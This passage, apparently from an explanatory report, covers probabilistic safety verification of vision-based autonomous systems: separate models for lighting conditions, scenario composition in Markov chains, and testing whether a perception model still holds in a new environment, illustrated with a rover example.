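The proof's intervals also assume independent examples, but the experiment's 181,000 results include about 362 from each approach to the same car. The intervals were still wide enough to be correct.

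### A separate model for each condition

An interval accounts for chance in the sample but not for a change in lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A single matrix for both conditions would misstate the accuracy in each, so they compute a separate matrix for each condition and build a Markov chain from it.

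They call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario. For every state in which a scenario can begin, they calculate b, the probability of a failure before it ends, and A, the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. If a second scenario follows the first, the probability of a failure in either is

b₁ + A₁b₂

In words, the system either fails in the first scenario, or survives it and fails in the second from whatever state it ended up in. The calculation can continue through any sequence of scenarios, such as bright, dark and bright again. It can also run backwards, from a limit on the probability of failure to the starting conditions that satisfy it. When the sequence isn't known in advance, further rules give an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds for any order of the scenarios. The second example, a simulated small racing car, uses straight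 sections and left and right turns as scenarios, so that one analysis can cover many tracks.

An average over conditions can hide large differences between them, as the rover example shows. Suppose nine out of ten test encounters took place in clear air and one in conditions with the rates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the probability that the rover keeps driving toward a person at least once in ten encounters.

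| Model | Probability in ten encounters |
|---|---|
| all in clear air | 3.3% |
| one matrix for all test encounters | 13% |
| all in the worse conditions | 73% |

A patrol on a steamy morning may have all ten encounters in the worse conditions, and the 13% figure would then be badly wrong.

### Checking the model in a new place

Before the rover moves to another building, the designer can test whether the old model still applies. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine this test with the original analysis. They first use data from one environment to build a model with intervals for its rates, and use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safe behaviour the model allows. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its true rates lie within the old intervals.

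The result is a level of confidence in a probability. For example, a designer may be 90% confident that the system behaves safely with a probability of at least 0.99. The 0.99 comes from the old model, and the 90% describes how well that model fits the new place. If the new data fit the model badly, the confidence falls while the 0.99 stays the same.

A simplified version for the rover covers only the rate at which it believes "no person" when a person is ahead. Suppose the old interval ran from 0 to 0.8%, and the designer considers every possible rate equally likely before seeing any data from the new building. If the rover makes this error once in 400 independent looks at people there, the probability that the true rate is inside the interval is 83%. If it makes the error six times, the probability is about 4%.

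These figures depend on the starting assumption, especially when there are few data. A designer who began by assuming that the new building was probably like the old one would get a higher probability from the same 400 looks. An assessor should therefore ask for this assumption along with the result.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on a standard simulation in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill and a network estimates the car's position from images. They report that the method reliably distinguished environments like the original from changed ones. Both tasks are far simpler than a waste store with people in it, where the model has many more rates to check and people appear in only some of the frames.

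If the probability for the new building comes out at 4%, the rover may still be safe there, but the designer can no longer rely on the old limit of 0.009 on the probability that it keeps driving toward a person. The designer then has to collect more frames in that building, fit new intervals and repeat the calculation before the rover works among people.
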